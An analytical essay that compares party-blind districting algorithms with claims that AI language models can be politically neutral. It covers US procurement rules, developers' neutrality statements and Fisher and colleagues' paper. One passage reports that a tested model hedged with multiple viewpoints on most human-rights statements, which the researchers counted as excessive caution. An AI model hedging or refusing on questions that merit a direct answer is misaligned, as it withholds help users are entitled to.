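# Party-Blind Districting Algorithms and the Claim That AI Models Can Be Politically Neutral by Default

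## District maps, default answers and the claims made for both

Redistricting means redrawing the boundaries of the areas that each elect a representative. American states do this for their congressional and legislative districts after each census, every ten years. In most states the legislature controls the process, so the people drawing the lines often have a stake in where they go. One proposed remedy is to have the maps drawn by a party-blind computer program, meaning one that uses no data on how people vote. Its maps still tend to favour one party, because voters cluster unevenly and the program's rules interact with that clustering.

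The US government and the companies that build AI models have recently made a similar claim about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They say a model can answer political questions without favouring a side, at least when nobody has asked it to take one. District maps are a good place to start examining this claim because the seats each party wins are easy to count.

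### How boundaries turn votes into seats

A plan is a complete division of a state into districts, and the enacted plan is the one the state has adopted into law. In most American legislative elections, each district elects one member, the candidate with the most votes. Votes for a losing candidate add nothing to a party's seat total, and neither do votes beyond what a winner needed, so the placement of district lines can affect how many seats each party wins.

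If 25 Blue voters and 25 Red voters are divided into five districts of ten, a Red mapmaker who can assign them freely can win four of the five seats. She puts nine Blue voters in one district and four in each of the others. Blue then wins one seat by 9 to 1 and loses four by 6 to 4, so Red holds four-fifths of the seats with half the vote. Filling a district with the other side's voters is called packing, and splitting the rest so that they fall short everywhere is called cracking. A Blue mapmaker could do the same in reverse. A plan drawn on purpose to favour a party or group is called a gerrymander.

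Real mapmakers have less freedom. They build districts out of precincts, the smallest areas for which officials report votes, and the law generally requires each district to be one connected piece with nearly the same population as the others. Many states also ask for compactness, meaning a regular shape, which can be measured in several competing ways. To account for geography, the example now places the 50 voters in ten precincts of five, arranged in two rows. The table shows how many voters in each precinct vote Blue.

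| | West | Mid-west | City | Mid-east | East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| South | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Blue still has 25 voters, but ten of them live in the city and the other 15 are a minority wherever they live. Each district consists of two precincts that share a side, which allows eight ways to divide the whole state. In four of them, the two city precincts form one district, which Blue wins 10 to 0 while losing all the others. In the other four, each city precinct is paired with a neighbouring precinct outside the city, and Blue wins two seats, the most it can win under any plan.

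A program that picked one of the eight plans at random would have no party data and no motive, and Blue, with half the vote, would win an average of one and a half of the five seats. Many people would think it sensible to add a rule that keeps the city in one district. Only four of the plans meet that rule, and Blue wins one seat in each. The rule doesn't mention any party, and whoever wrote it may have been thinking only of the city's residents.

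The eight plans are a simplified version of what researchers call an ensemble, a large set of computer-drawn alternatives that all follow the same stated rules. The range of results across an ensemble is its baseline. In a real state, which has an enormous number of possible plans, an enacted plan is an outlier if its result lies at or beyond the edge of the baseline. People who suspect a gerrymander look for such outliers.

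The lottery has procedural neutrality because the process takes no account of who gains or loses. Whether it also has neutrality of effect, meaning that no side ends up better off than it should be under a stated standard, depends on the standard. The lottery fails if half the votes should bring half the seats, but it passes if the standard is whatever this geography yields under these rules, though only because the lottery itself then supplies the standard. The problem also arises in real states. The political scientists Jowei Chen and Jonathan Rodden found that party-blind maps of Florida favoured Republicans.

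### Where a model's default answers come from

A language model produces text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. Its developer first trains it on a vast body of writing, adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. At this stage the model continues any passage, including a political one, in a way that the training text makes likely. The developer then trains the model on preferences. People compare alternative answers, or another model grades them against written principles, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes one version, in which the company rewards answers that come closer to a list of written character traits. One of those traits is that a reader should be unable to tell whether the model is conservative or liberal. Finally, whoever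 deploys the model usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before the conversation starts. Anthropic has found that political instructions in the system prompt can change the answers substantially.

Default behaviour is how a model answers when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for a particular stance. It still depends on people's choices of training text, of raters or traits, and of wording for the system prompt. Even if a developer made all those choices without considering party, the answers would depend on who wrote the text and who rated the replies. Controlled tests have often found a left-of-centre lean in chatbots, whether or not anyone intended one. The default also varies with the product, so a claim that a model is neutral by default is incomplete unless it names the setting. Anthropic's even-handedness instructions,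 for example, apply on its own website, while businesses that connect to Claude through their own software can configure it to reflect their own values.

### What the US government requires

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows federal agencies to buy language models only if their developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles", and it does not regulate the private market. The first principle, truth-seeking, covers factual accuracy and the admission of uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, is more relevant here and combines three different demands.

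Trump's order sets three different requirements. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of ideological dogmas, with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as the only example given. On its face, this requires a neutral result. The second requirement limits what developers may do intentionally. They "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. The third is procedural. In the instructions for carrying out the order, Trump told officials to let vendors meet the duty of transparency about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, specifications or evaluations, which a developer with a declared slant could apparently do.

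The eight-plan lottery's designer would easily pass the test of intention and would have no partisan judgment to disclose. It is much harder to say whether the lottery itself would count as a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". The verb "manipulate" suggests purpose, so a vendor's lawyer could argue that even the order's requirement for the product covers only deliberate slant, and not a lean that nobody intended.

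The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and purchasing, issued guidance on carrying out the order on 11 December 2025. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), OMB restated the neutrality principle without the reference to DEI and told agencies to require compliance in every new contract for a language model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and had to include a way for staff to report offending outputs. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it, and it is not binding on national security systems.

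Most of what OMB requires is paperwork. At a minimum, an agency must ask the vendor for:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a summary "card" describing the model, the system or the data;
- resources for users, such as tutorials;
- a channel for complaints about outputs that break the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance may also ask about system prompts, content filters and the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests that give the model paired prompts on political topics. OMB did not say which test to use or what score would be good enough. Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves. The objection is fair, but an outside examiner would solve only part of the problem, because OMB set no standard for the examiner to apply.

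Agencies have since worded the requirement differently. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's common purchasing, spent 2026 drafting a standard contract clause. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the March draft asked contractors to "make commercial efforts" to ensure compliance with the principles, while the June draft simply required them to ensure it. Another firm, Venable (2026), noted that the June draft also forbade contractors to intentionally embed partisan judgments through the selection of training data, fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) or system prompts. The ban covered nearly every stage at which defaults form but, again, did not cover partisan judgments that a contractor embedded unintentionally.

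Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final clause, effective 19 October 2026, mostly drops the June draft's phrase "unbiased AI principles" and its ban on embedding partisan judgments. A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. This requirement is more modest than the draft's and probably more honest, since a contractor can show effort more easily than neutrality. The government keeps the right to run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and it may suspend a model at any time. Contractors must also report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias in the output, though they can detect such an increase only if they already have a way to measure bias.

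The Pentagon kept the older language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October that calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and gives contracting staff template wording to "document, solicit, and enforce" the original principles. A company selling the same model to both could therefore sign two quite different commitments about the model's politics in a single month.

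### What the companies promise

OpenAI has made the boldest statement, opening *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) with the sentence "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction", which describes a result. To measure this, the company listed five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, voicing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another, and refusing political questions without good reason. A second model grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate the objectivity it wants, and even those do not score zero. That may only mean the rubric is strict, as OpenAI describes it, but it makes "no bias" an ideal to approach.

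OpenAI's more formal commitments are narrower. Its Model Spec is a public document setting out how its models should behave. The first version (OpenAI, 2024), released in May 2024, treated controversial topics as a matter for adjustable defaults rather than fixed rules. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company explained that objectivity is a default which users and developers can override, but only by explicit instruction, so that a shift of stance stays visible. It also pledged never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to compromise objectivity intentionally. OpenAI could keep that pledge even if the training text or the raters had already biased the model, because the pledge covers only the intentional use of system messages. The company acknowledges that the Spec is partly a target and does not guarantee present behaviour. The Express Tribune's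 *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* reported that OpenAI had deleted that phrase from a policy document, while a spokesperson maintained that objectivity was still central.

Anthropic's promises are mostly about how Claude will answer. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues set out the values and behaviour that the company trains for. By default, they want people across the political spectrum to regard Claude as fair and trustworthy, and "rightly" so, which means Claude has to deserve that reputation. To that end, Claude should give balanced information, avoid volunteering political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Businesses deploying the model may generally change these defaults.

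One item on the list, that Claude should try to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, works rather like the rule about keeping the city whole. Somebody, or some training process, has to decide which questions lack consensus. Treating a question as settled will often suit one party better than the other, even when the person who made that decision looked only at the evidence and was right.

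In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic stated its aim in a form that is easier to check: equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour for different political viewpoints. A tester can send mirrored requests from left and right and compare the replies. This checks for equal treatment, but two equally thorough essays may not sway their readers equally. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 account that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". It published that account under some pressure, after David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, had accused the company of pushing liberal ideology, though Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic dated its training for even-handedness to early 2024.

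The other large American developers have said less about neutrality, and they do not all mean the same thing by it. Google's published approach is that its Gemini app should not express a particular opinion or set of beliefs unless the user tells it to. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it said its goal was to remove bias and enable the model to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. xAI has promoted Grok as truth-seeking, which differs from balance because a truth-seeking model would side with one party whenever that party was right. Anthropic has run its mirrored requests on models from all three companies, but the scores measure how far those models meet Anthropic's idea of fairness, not whether they meet their own developers' ideas of it.

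A developer could keep nearly all of these promises, with no partisan aim and equal courtesy to every viewpoint, and still release a model whose answers, taken together, help one side. A mapmaker who picks one of the eight plans at random can also help one side without intending to, but she, unlike the developer, can count the seats afterwards. If a party-blind map program is not neutral in its results, what can a neutral default mean?

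## Arguments about whether neutrality is possible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no AI model can be completely neutral, whatever its developer does. They take much of their case from political philosophy, where writers have debated for decades whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of what makes a life worth living. Those philosophers were thinking mainly of religions and ways of life, but their distinctions also apply to political parties, because people who disagree about neutrality often have different ideas of what is supposed to be neutral.

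### Procedure, aim and effect

Neutrality can refer to a rule's process (procedural neutrality), its result (neutrality of effect), or the motive for adopting it (neutrality of aim). A rule has neutrality of aim if nobody adopted it to favour a side.

The American philosopher John Rawls judged a state's neutrality mostly by its aims. In a passage that Fisher and colleagues quote, he suggested that a neutral state does nothing "intended to favor or promote" one comprehensive doctrine, or general outlook on life and morality, over another. He thought his own theory of justice could pass that test but not a test of effect. *Perfectionism for Neutralists* (Lowry 2011) defines neutrality of effect as forbidding the state to make any conception of the good more likely to flourish or die out than it otherwise would be. Rawls also used "procedural neutrality" in a stricter sense, for a procedure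 that people can justify without appealing to moral values, or by appealing only to values such as impartiality.

Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, describes a case in which a rule meets two standards of neutrality but fails a third. A local authority that has always banned team sports on its field lifts the ban and lets any group sign up to play whatever it likes. Many residents want to play softball, and a handful want to play cricket. The rule has procedural neutrality, since everyone signs up on the same terms, and neutrality of aim, since the authority had no wish to promote softball. But it fails a standard that requires the change to help both groups equally, because the softball players now have somewhere to play while the cricketers still can't raise enough people for a game.

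Few people would think the cricketers had much of a complaint, because they lose out only through being a small group. Blue's disadvantage in the ten-precinct state is much harder to defend, because Blue has exactly as many voters as Red and loses out because of where its voters live. A critic of a blind rule therefore has to show that its effects are unequal and explain why that particular inequality matters.

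Patten thinks aim and effect both fail as general tests of neutrality. Suppose legislators make the majority's religion the official one because they expect this to increase respect for the state, and they take no view on whether the religion is true. They pass the test of aim, although the state now openly prefers one religion. The test of effect is too strict, since almost nothing passes it. Even basic freedoms make unpopular ways of life less likely to survive than they would be in a society that locked people into them.

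His alternative is neutrality of treatment, which requires the state to give rival conceptions equal help or hindrance without guaranteeing them equal success. A philanthropist who gives two projects the same sum treats them equally, even if one then does better. Anthropic's mirrored requests test for something similar, but the help an essay gives is harder to compare than a sum of money. If one side's essay is weaker because that side had worse arguments available, a tester has to decide whether that counts as unequal treatment.

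### The choice of baseline

The philosopher Joseph Raz set a stricter standard in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where being neutral means helping or hindering rivals equally. Iwasa's *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010) defends Raz's claim that this is unattainable. One of Raz's examples is Uruguay, which had no commercial ties with either side when Ethiopia and Somalia were at war. Suppose Uruguay could have exported something useful to both countries but scarce in only one. If withholding it counts as hindering, neutrality required Uruguay to start supplying the country with the shortage. On the ordinary understanding, starting to supply one side with militarily useful goods during the war would have broken Uruguay's neutrality. The answer depends on the baseline used to measure help and hindrance, and Raz saw no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to another.

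Wojciech Sadurski, a critic of Raz, replied that countries at war have rational expectations about who will supply them, and that these expectations can settle what counts as neutral. Iwasa answers that expectations vary with people's assumptions. That is true of wars, but people can also agree on a baseline and write it down. The eight-plan lottery works as a baseline because anybody can list the plans and count the seats. Somebody still had to choose the lottery as the standard, so a weaker version of Raz's point holds, which is that the baseline is a convention its users have to defend. Other possible baselines include the proposal by Jonathan Stray and colleagues to define neutrality as balanced approval from opposing groups.

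Iwasa adds an arithmetic argument. If one citizen wants −4 units of some good and another wants 6, a state that provides 1 is equally far from both. But if a third citizen wants exactly 1, providing 1 favours her, and no number is equally far from all three. Providing 1,000 would make the distances proportionally similar (1,004, 994 and 999), but it is far from what any of them wants. With millions of citizens, an equidistant point almost certainly doesn't exist.

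The arithmetic is right, but equal distance is a strange requirement. Most people wouldn't accuse a state of bias because one citizen wanted the compromise. A language model can also describe all three positions without supplying any of them, which Iwasa's state cannot do. It would still have to decide which positions to describe and how much space to give each.

### Vickrey's proposal and Altman's reply

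The hope that automation could take politics out of redistricting predates the first districting programs. Steingart, in *Law, computing and redistricting in the 1960s*, traces the first call for automatic districting to the economist William Vickrey in 1961. Vickrey wanted "an automatic and impersonal procedure" and outlined an algorithm in general terms, without calling for a computer. Politicians would agree on the goals, starting with equal populations and compact districts, but could not submit their own maps. The procedure would then build a plan from census blocks with no further human input. Vickrey thought it would be easy to write rules that worked nearly as well as a genuinely disinterested commission.

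Two years later James Weaver and Sidney Hess, colleagues at a chemical company, published one of the first computer methods for drawing districts. Weaver recalled realising that a computer could do this "blind to politics" if its memory held no party affiliations. Ronald Reagan later put the idea more bluntly: "feed into the computer all the factors except political registration."

The political scientist Micah Altman replied in detail in *Is Automation the Answer?*, a chapter of his 1990s Caltech doctoral thesis. He argued that neutrality depends on the process, the goals and the effects of pursuing those goals in a particular place, and that automation covers only the process. Under Vickrey's scheme, people make every decision at the start, when they write the instructions, and those decisions remain political. People don't agree on a list of neutral goals, and even an agreed goal must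 be turned into a formula. Altman cites a survey that lists close to two dozen measures of compactness, and he found that compactness rules can themselves have partisan consequences.

The instructions also include the search method, which matters because a computer can't examine every plan. Altman calculated that a computer checking a million California plans every second since the universe began would still not have finished. Practical programs therefore rely on rules of thumb, and their results often depend on which rules they use and where they start. One early method from Ohio State University tended to draw a large central district with the others radiating from it. Arizona's 1980 plan used the same arrangement for a racial gerrymander. A mapmaker who wanted that result could have gotten it by choosing this method.

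Altman accepted that his main objection defeats only the strongest claim for automation, that it is neutral in itself. Vickrey claimed more modestly that a machine could faithfully carry out goals politicians had already chosen. Altman doubted this too, partly because he thought computers of the time could not recognise communities or weigh social values. His doubt about recognising communities is less convincing today, but even with a better computer, somebody must still decide how much weight to give communities relative to compactness.

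*Not a Job for Siri*, an article by Common Cause, an American group that campaigns against gerrymandering, adds that a vast number of maps can meet the same criteria, so somebody must pick one. Choosing the map at random would remove that choice but not the earlier ones. Developers who train a language model make similar choices when they write instructions for raters, select a training method and decide which model to start from.

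### Why Fisher and colleagues call neutrality in AI impossible

Fisher and colleagues give several theoretical reasons to think neutrality is impossible. Neutrality affirms particular values, such as tolerance and civility. The political spectrum has no neutral point, since moderate views are also political positions. Staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can verify neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden.

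Patten has a good answer to the first reason. He treats neutrality as a "downstream" value, which people adopt because they already care about something else, such as a fair opportunity for everyone to pursue their own idea of a good life. Neutrality of this kind needs no neutral foundation, and it can give way when something more important is at stake. Fisher and colleagues concede that a form of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind it. The last reason shows only that neutrality is hard to verify, since uncertain effects can still be estimated, as pollsters and economists routinely do.

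The technical arguments against neutrality concern how developers build models. Biases can enter through the training text and the raters, often unintentionally. Models' answers also vary by chance, so a model that was neutral on average could still sometimes give a slanted answer. These are good reasons to expect some bias and to test many answers instead of one. They don't establish that the biases must add up to a lean in one direction, though in practice they often have.

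The paper also discusses whether neutrality is desirable. Neutrality can be a way to respect people's right to make up their own minds, but it can require a model to include worse information if one side's sources are less reliable.

Fisher and colleagues reject complete neutrality, but they cite Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose ways to approximate it. This is an awkward use of Raz, since Iwasa reads him as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality. The two ideas are compatible if neutrality has degrees only relative to an agreed baseline. People need such a standard before they can say clearly that one model is closer to neutral than another.

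The paper offers eight approximations. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole model and one to all the models in use.

| Applies to | Approximation | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing, and refusing mainly one side's questions is itself a bias |
| One answer | Avoidance | The model gives related facts but no direct answer | The answer may frustrate the user, and the choice of facts can imply a view |
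| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out all reasonable viewpoints | Somebody must define "reasonable", and weak views can look as credible as strong ones |
| One answer | Output transparency | The model labels a slanted answer as slanted | The slant may still influence the reader |
| Whole model | Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike | Users lose personalised answers, and the common answer may be slanted |
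| Whole model | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's leaning | It can entrench what users already believe |
| Whole model | System transparency | The developer documents the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
| All models | Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings compete | Users get contradictory answers and need to know how each model leans |

Fisher and colleagues compare these approaches on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and none does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, falling short only on control. It is also the nearest equivalent to a party-blind map program. They write it as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), which means that the model M gives roughly the same answer to question x whether it has information K or L about the user. A model that gave every user the same left-wing answer would satisfy the formula perfectly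 so, as with the sports field, treating everyone equally can still produce a result that suits one side.

The formula for diversity has a different weakness. It requires the variance of the models' answers, a measure of how widely they spread, to exceed some threshold k. A market could meet that requirement even if every model leaned left, some slightly and some heavily. The formula would also need to require some balance around a centre, and locating that centre again requires a baseline.

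Reasonable pluralism is the approximation closest to what OpenAI and Anthropic promise. The paper's own experiment shows how much this approach depends on deciding which questions are open. Fisher and colleagues put several kinds of question to models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. On matters of political opinion, they wanted a range of viewpoints, which GPT-4o gave 99.3% of the time. On 48 statements based on the UN's declaration of human rights, they wanted a direct answer, but Claude offered several viewpoints on 68.8% of them, which they counted as excessive caution. Many readers would agree, but Fisher and colleagues describe their choice of desired behaviours as subjective, and a different team could have chosen differently.

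### Degrees of partisanship

Even if no procedure is neutral in all its effects, some can be more partisan than others. In the ten-precinct state, Blue wins one seat under a Red mapmaker, two under a Blue mapmaker and an average of one and a half under the lottery. If the standard is half the seats for half the votes, Blue should have two and a half. The Red plan misses that by one and a half seats, the lottery by one and the Blue plan by half a seat, so the Blue gerrymander is the most neutral of the three by this standard. If the standard is the lottery's own average, the two gerrymanders are equally far off, in opposite directions.

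Intent affects what happens next, even though the Blue plan's good score might suggest that it is irrelevant. The lottery produces the Red mapmaker's preferred result half the time, so a single map can't show whether anyone was cheating. Over five redistrictings with the same voters, she would get that result every time, while the lottery would have only a 1 in 32 chance of doing so. When the voters move, she will look for a new way to win, whereas the lottery's lean may shrink or reverse. A developer who wants its models to help one party can likewise keep adjusting each new version until it does. Nobody is working to preserve an accidental lean, though somebody may start to after noticing that it is useful.

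The best case for procedural neutrality doesn't require equal results. If officials fix and publish the rules in advance, the losing side can check that nobody chose the outcome in order to beat it. Fisher and colleagues are right that nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intentions, but intentions matter less under a fixed procedure because there are fewer opportunities to act on them. Weaver and Hess had such a procedure in mind for judges who had to replace an unlawful map and didn't want to look partisan. Language models are harder to check this way. An opponent can rerun a map program on an ordinary computer, but hardly anyone outside the largest companies could repeat a leading model's training, even with full instructions.

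However, whoever picks the rules can often foresee their effects. Vickrey knew this, and Altman reports that he wanted the results to be unpredictable so that politicians bargaining over goals couldn't tell which map they would get. Altman compares the idea to Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. But the procedure must also reliably achieve the agreed goals, so it has to be predictable in that respect and unpredictable in every other respect the politicians care about. An incumbent may be unable to predict what will happen to her own seat, but a party strategist needs only the average effect, which is much easier to estimate. Red's strategist can see that the rule keeping the city whole reduces Blue's average number of seats without knowing which of the eight plans will be selected. She can propose the rule in the name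 of community, and it will still favor Red on average even though every later step is party-blind.

A developer can do the same by trying several sets of instructions for its raters, measuring how the resulting models lean and keeping the set it prefers. Even if the developer has no preference, a lean that was accidental before the test becomes a decision if the developer leaves the instructions alone after learning whom they favor. It may have good reasons for that decision, such as accuracy, and publishing the measured effects along with the rules would let outsiders judge those reasons. A requirement that covers only intentional bias could prevent this disclosure, because it gives a vendor a reason not to run the test.

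## Simulated maps drawn without party data

The most direct way to find out which party a blind procedure favours is to run it many times and count the seats each party wins. Chen and Rodden did this for Florida in *Unintentional Gerrymandering* (2013), using the 2000 presidential election, in which the Republican George W. Bush and the Democrat Al Gore nearly tied. Because the votes were split almost evenly, each candidate should carry about half the districts if the procedure favours neither party.

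### Florida's tied election

Chen and Rodden built their districts from Florida's 6,045 precincts, which averaged 986 presidential voters each. Their program used each precinct's location and population but no data on party or race. They used the votes only afterwards, to see who would have won each district.

They wrote two versions of the program. The compact version has three steps:

1. Treat every precinct as a district of its own.
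2. Pick a district at random and merge it with whichever bordering district has the nearest centre. Repeat until the required number of districts remains.
3. Find the two bordering districts that differ most in population and move one precinct from the larger to the smaller. Choose the precinct whose distance from its old district's centre most exceeds its distance from the new one's, and never break a district in two. Repeat until every district is within 5% of the ideal population.

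A preference for compact shapes might produce a partisan lean, for example by forcing Miami's most Democratic precincts into the same districts, so Chen and Rodden's second version ignores shape. It merges each chosen district with a random neighbour, then evens out the populations by repeatedly moving a random precinct from the most populous district to an adjoining one, as long as both districts stay connected.

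Chen and Rodden ran each version 25 times at each of a range of legislature sizes, from 2 districts to 200. With 25 districts, the number Florida had in Congress after the 2000 census, Bush carried an average of 61.2% of the compact districts and 63.5% of the non-compact ones. His share in the compact plans ranged from 56% to 68%, or 14 to 17 seats. In a separate batch of 250 non-compact plans, he carried between 14 and 19 districts. Chen and Rodden also examined plans with 40 and 120 districts, the sizes of Florida's state senate and house. Bush carried more districts than Gore in every plan of these three sizes.

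The congressional plan that Florida's Republican legislature enacted in 2002 had 17 Bush districts, at the top of the range for the compact simulated plans. Republicans may well have drawn it for their own advantage, but the seat count doesn't prove that, since a program without party data produced the same number. Every plan that Democratic legislators submitted also had more Bush districts than Gore districts. Those plans are weaker evidence than the simulations, because the Democrats may have been protecting incumbents or offering only plans that a Republican legislature might pass.

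### How a clustered party loses seats

Gore won more than 80% of the vote in almost 800 Florida precincts, while Bush did so in only 80. The heavily Democratic precincts also tend to be next to one another. A program that starts in downtown Miami will therefore keep adding Democratic precincts until it has enough people for a district, which Democrats win by a huge margin. If it starts in a strongly Republican rural precinct, it usually has to take in areas that are more politically mixed before it reaches the required population, so Republicans win by less and waste fewer votes.

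Many Democrats outside the big cities live in college towns such as Gainesville or in places such as Ocala that grew up around railways and industry. These towns are too small to fill a district, and voters in the moderately Republican areas around them outvote the Democrats.

Both effects appear in a state made up of 15 precincts in a row along a coast, with 100 voters in each. The first three precincts are a city, where 90 voters in each precinct vote Blue. Two others are towns with 60 Blue voters each, and the ten rural precincts have 36 each. Blue has 750 of the 1,500 votes, exactly half. There is only one way to divide the row into five connected districts of three precincts:

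| District | Precincts | Blue votes | Red votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three city | 270 | 30 | Blue |
| 2 | Three rural | 108 | 192 | Red |
| 3 | One town, two rural | 132 | 168 | Red |
| 4 | Three rural | 108 | 192 | Red |
| 5 | One town, two rural | 132 | 168 | Red |

Blue wins one of the five seats. It needed 151 votes in the city and got 270, so 119 were surplus, and its 480 votes in the other four districts elected nobody, for a total of 599 wasted votes. Red wasted only 146, counting its 30 losing votes in the city and its 116 surplus votes in the other districts.

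The requirement that districts be connected was enough in this state, as it was in Florida, even without a rule about keeping the city whole. A Blue mapmaker who could ignore that requirement would put each of the three city precincts in a separate district with two rural ones and win each district by 162 to 138. She could then join the two towns to one rural precinct and win a fourth seat by 156 to 144.

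The number of districts also affects how far a blind map leans, even though it looks like a purely administrative choice. If every precinct in the row elected its own member, Blue would win five of 15 seats, a third instead of a fifth, because the countryside could no longer outvote the towns. The Florida simulations followed the same pattern. With two districts, each party always won one. As the number of districts grew, the Republican share rose quickly, then declined slowly as smaller Democratic towns began to win their own seats, though on average it stayed above half.

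### States where the lean is smaller or reversed

Chen and Rodden ran the same programs on the other states for which they could match precinct results to boundaries, 20 in all. Few of those states had had a tied election, so Chen and Rodden shifted every precinct's result by the same amount to make the statewide vote even. In around half the states, the average Republican advantage was more than 5% of the seats. The advantage tended to be largest where Democrats were most concentrated in dense areas and smaller in the South and West.

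In New Jersey, the simulated maps leaned modestly towards the Democrats, whose voters are spread fairly evenly along an urban corridor with no large rural area around it. Chen and Rodden point out that if Republicans in New Jersey and neighbouring Pennsylvania proposed plans with an identical 10% bias in their favour, the New Jersey plan would deserve more suspicion. In Georgia, even a plan Democrats had drawn aggressively for themselves did not quite cancel the Republican advantage in the simulations.

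Massachusetts is a stranger case, because Republicans lose out there by not being clustered enough. Republican candidates often get between 30% and 40% of the vote in statewide races, yet by 2018 the party had not won a US House seat there since 1994. Duchin, Gladkova and colleagues (2018), in *Locating the representational baseline*, explained this without simulating any maps. For each of 13 statewide elections, they ranked the state's towns or precincts by Republican margin per resident and combined them from the top until the Republican lead ran out. If the combined places still had too few people to make up one of nine districts of equal population, no Republican district was possible. This holds for districts of any shape, including ones whose parts don't touch.

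In five of the 13 elections, a Republican district was impossible. One was the 2000 presidential race, in which Bush won 35.2% of the two-party vote in Massachusetts but carried only 31 of its 351 towns. The largest group of towns with a Bush majority had 426,304 residents, and a district needed about 705,000. No map made of whole towns could have given Republicans a seat with those votes, so gerrymandering could not have deprived them of one. Donald Trump won almost the same share in 2016, 35.3%, but his support varied much more from place to place. There were enough Trump precincts to fill as many as three districts, if the districts didn't have to be connected.

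*Asymmetry in Political Geography and Compactness in Districting* (2021) reports simulations of ten states and differs from Duchin and colleagues on Massachusetts, where it puts the Republicans' expected share at 1.8 congressional seats. The choice of election may explain some of the difference, since Duchin and colleagues found that at least one Republican district was arithmetically possible in eight of their 13 races. In the ten-state study, the measures of bias conflicted in Massachusetts and Maryland, but all of them showed a Republican advantage in the other eight states.

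Clustering can therefore hurt or help a party, depending on its share of the vote. A party with half the vote can lose seats because its voters are too concentrated, while a party with a third of the vote may need some concentration to win any seats. Predicting which way a blind map will lean requires knowing both how many voters each party has and where they live.

### Compactness and the cost of correcting the lean

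Altman warned in the 1990s that compactness rules can have partisan consequences. The same geography explains why, because a rule about shape affects a concentrated party differently from a scattered one. Borodin, Lev and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of effect in *Little House (Seat) on the Prairie*, using precinct results from Pennsylvania, North Carolina and Wisconsin and a program that searches for the best map for a given goal. Strict compactness rules made extreme gerrymanders harder for both parties, but in most cases they left the Republicans, as the rural party, relatively more room to gerrymander. Under the strictest rules, even a map drawn to help the Democrats sometimes couldn't win them their proportional share of seats. Republicans also had an advantage in the most compact maps, which the program drew without trying to help either party.

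This is consistent with the Florida result, although the two seem to conflict. There, the program that ignored shape favoured Republicans slightly more than the compact one did. A program that ignores both shape and party would join a slice of Miami to the countryside only by chance, so most of its odd-looking districts do not help Democrats. Relaxing a compactness rule lets a mapmaker split up a city, but she needs party data to use that freedom well.

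Borodin and colleagues found maps that were fair to both parties, but those maps were far from the most compact. The Polsby-Popper score, a common measure of compactness, gives a district's area as a percentage of the area of a circle with the same perimeter, so a circle scores 100 and a very ragged shape scores close to zero. The most compact map they found for Pennsylvania averaged 44, and one they drew for partisan fairness averaged 26. Both were more compact than the state's actual 2011 plan, which scored 16.

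Schutzman (2020), in *Trade-Offs in Fair Redistricting*, measured how much compactness a state must give up for a fairer result. Schutzman defined fairness as partisan symmetry, which means that either party would win the same number of seats with the same share of the vote. If Republicans would win eight of North Carolina's 13 seats with 52% of the vote, for example, Democrats should also win eight with 52%. Schutzman estimated each plan's seats at every possible vote share by shifting the vote equally in every district, then scored the plan from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect symmetry.

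The program began with random plans for North Carolina and Pennsylvania and made small random changes that improved compactness, symmetry or both. Schutzman then picked out the plans that no other plan beat on both measures. In North Carolina, the most compact plans scored about 0.99 for symmetry, so a mapmaker who considered only shape would still treat the parties nearly equally. In Pennsylvania, the most compact plans scored about 0.92. The real plans that courts had found to be egregious Republican gerrymanders in the two states scored around 0.9, so drawing Pennsylvania's districts for compactness alone produced almost as much asymmetry as deliberate gerrymandering.

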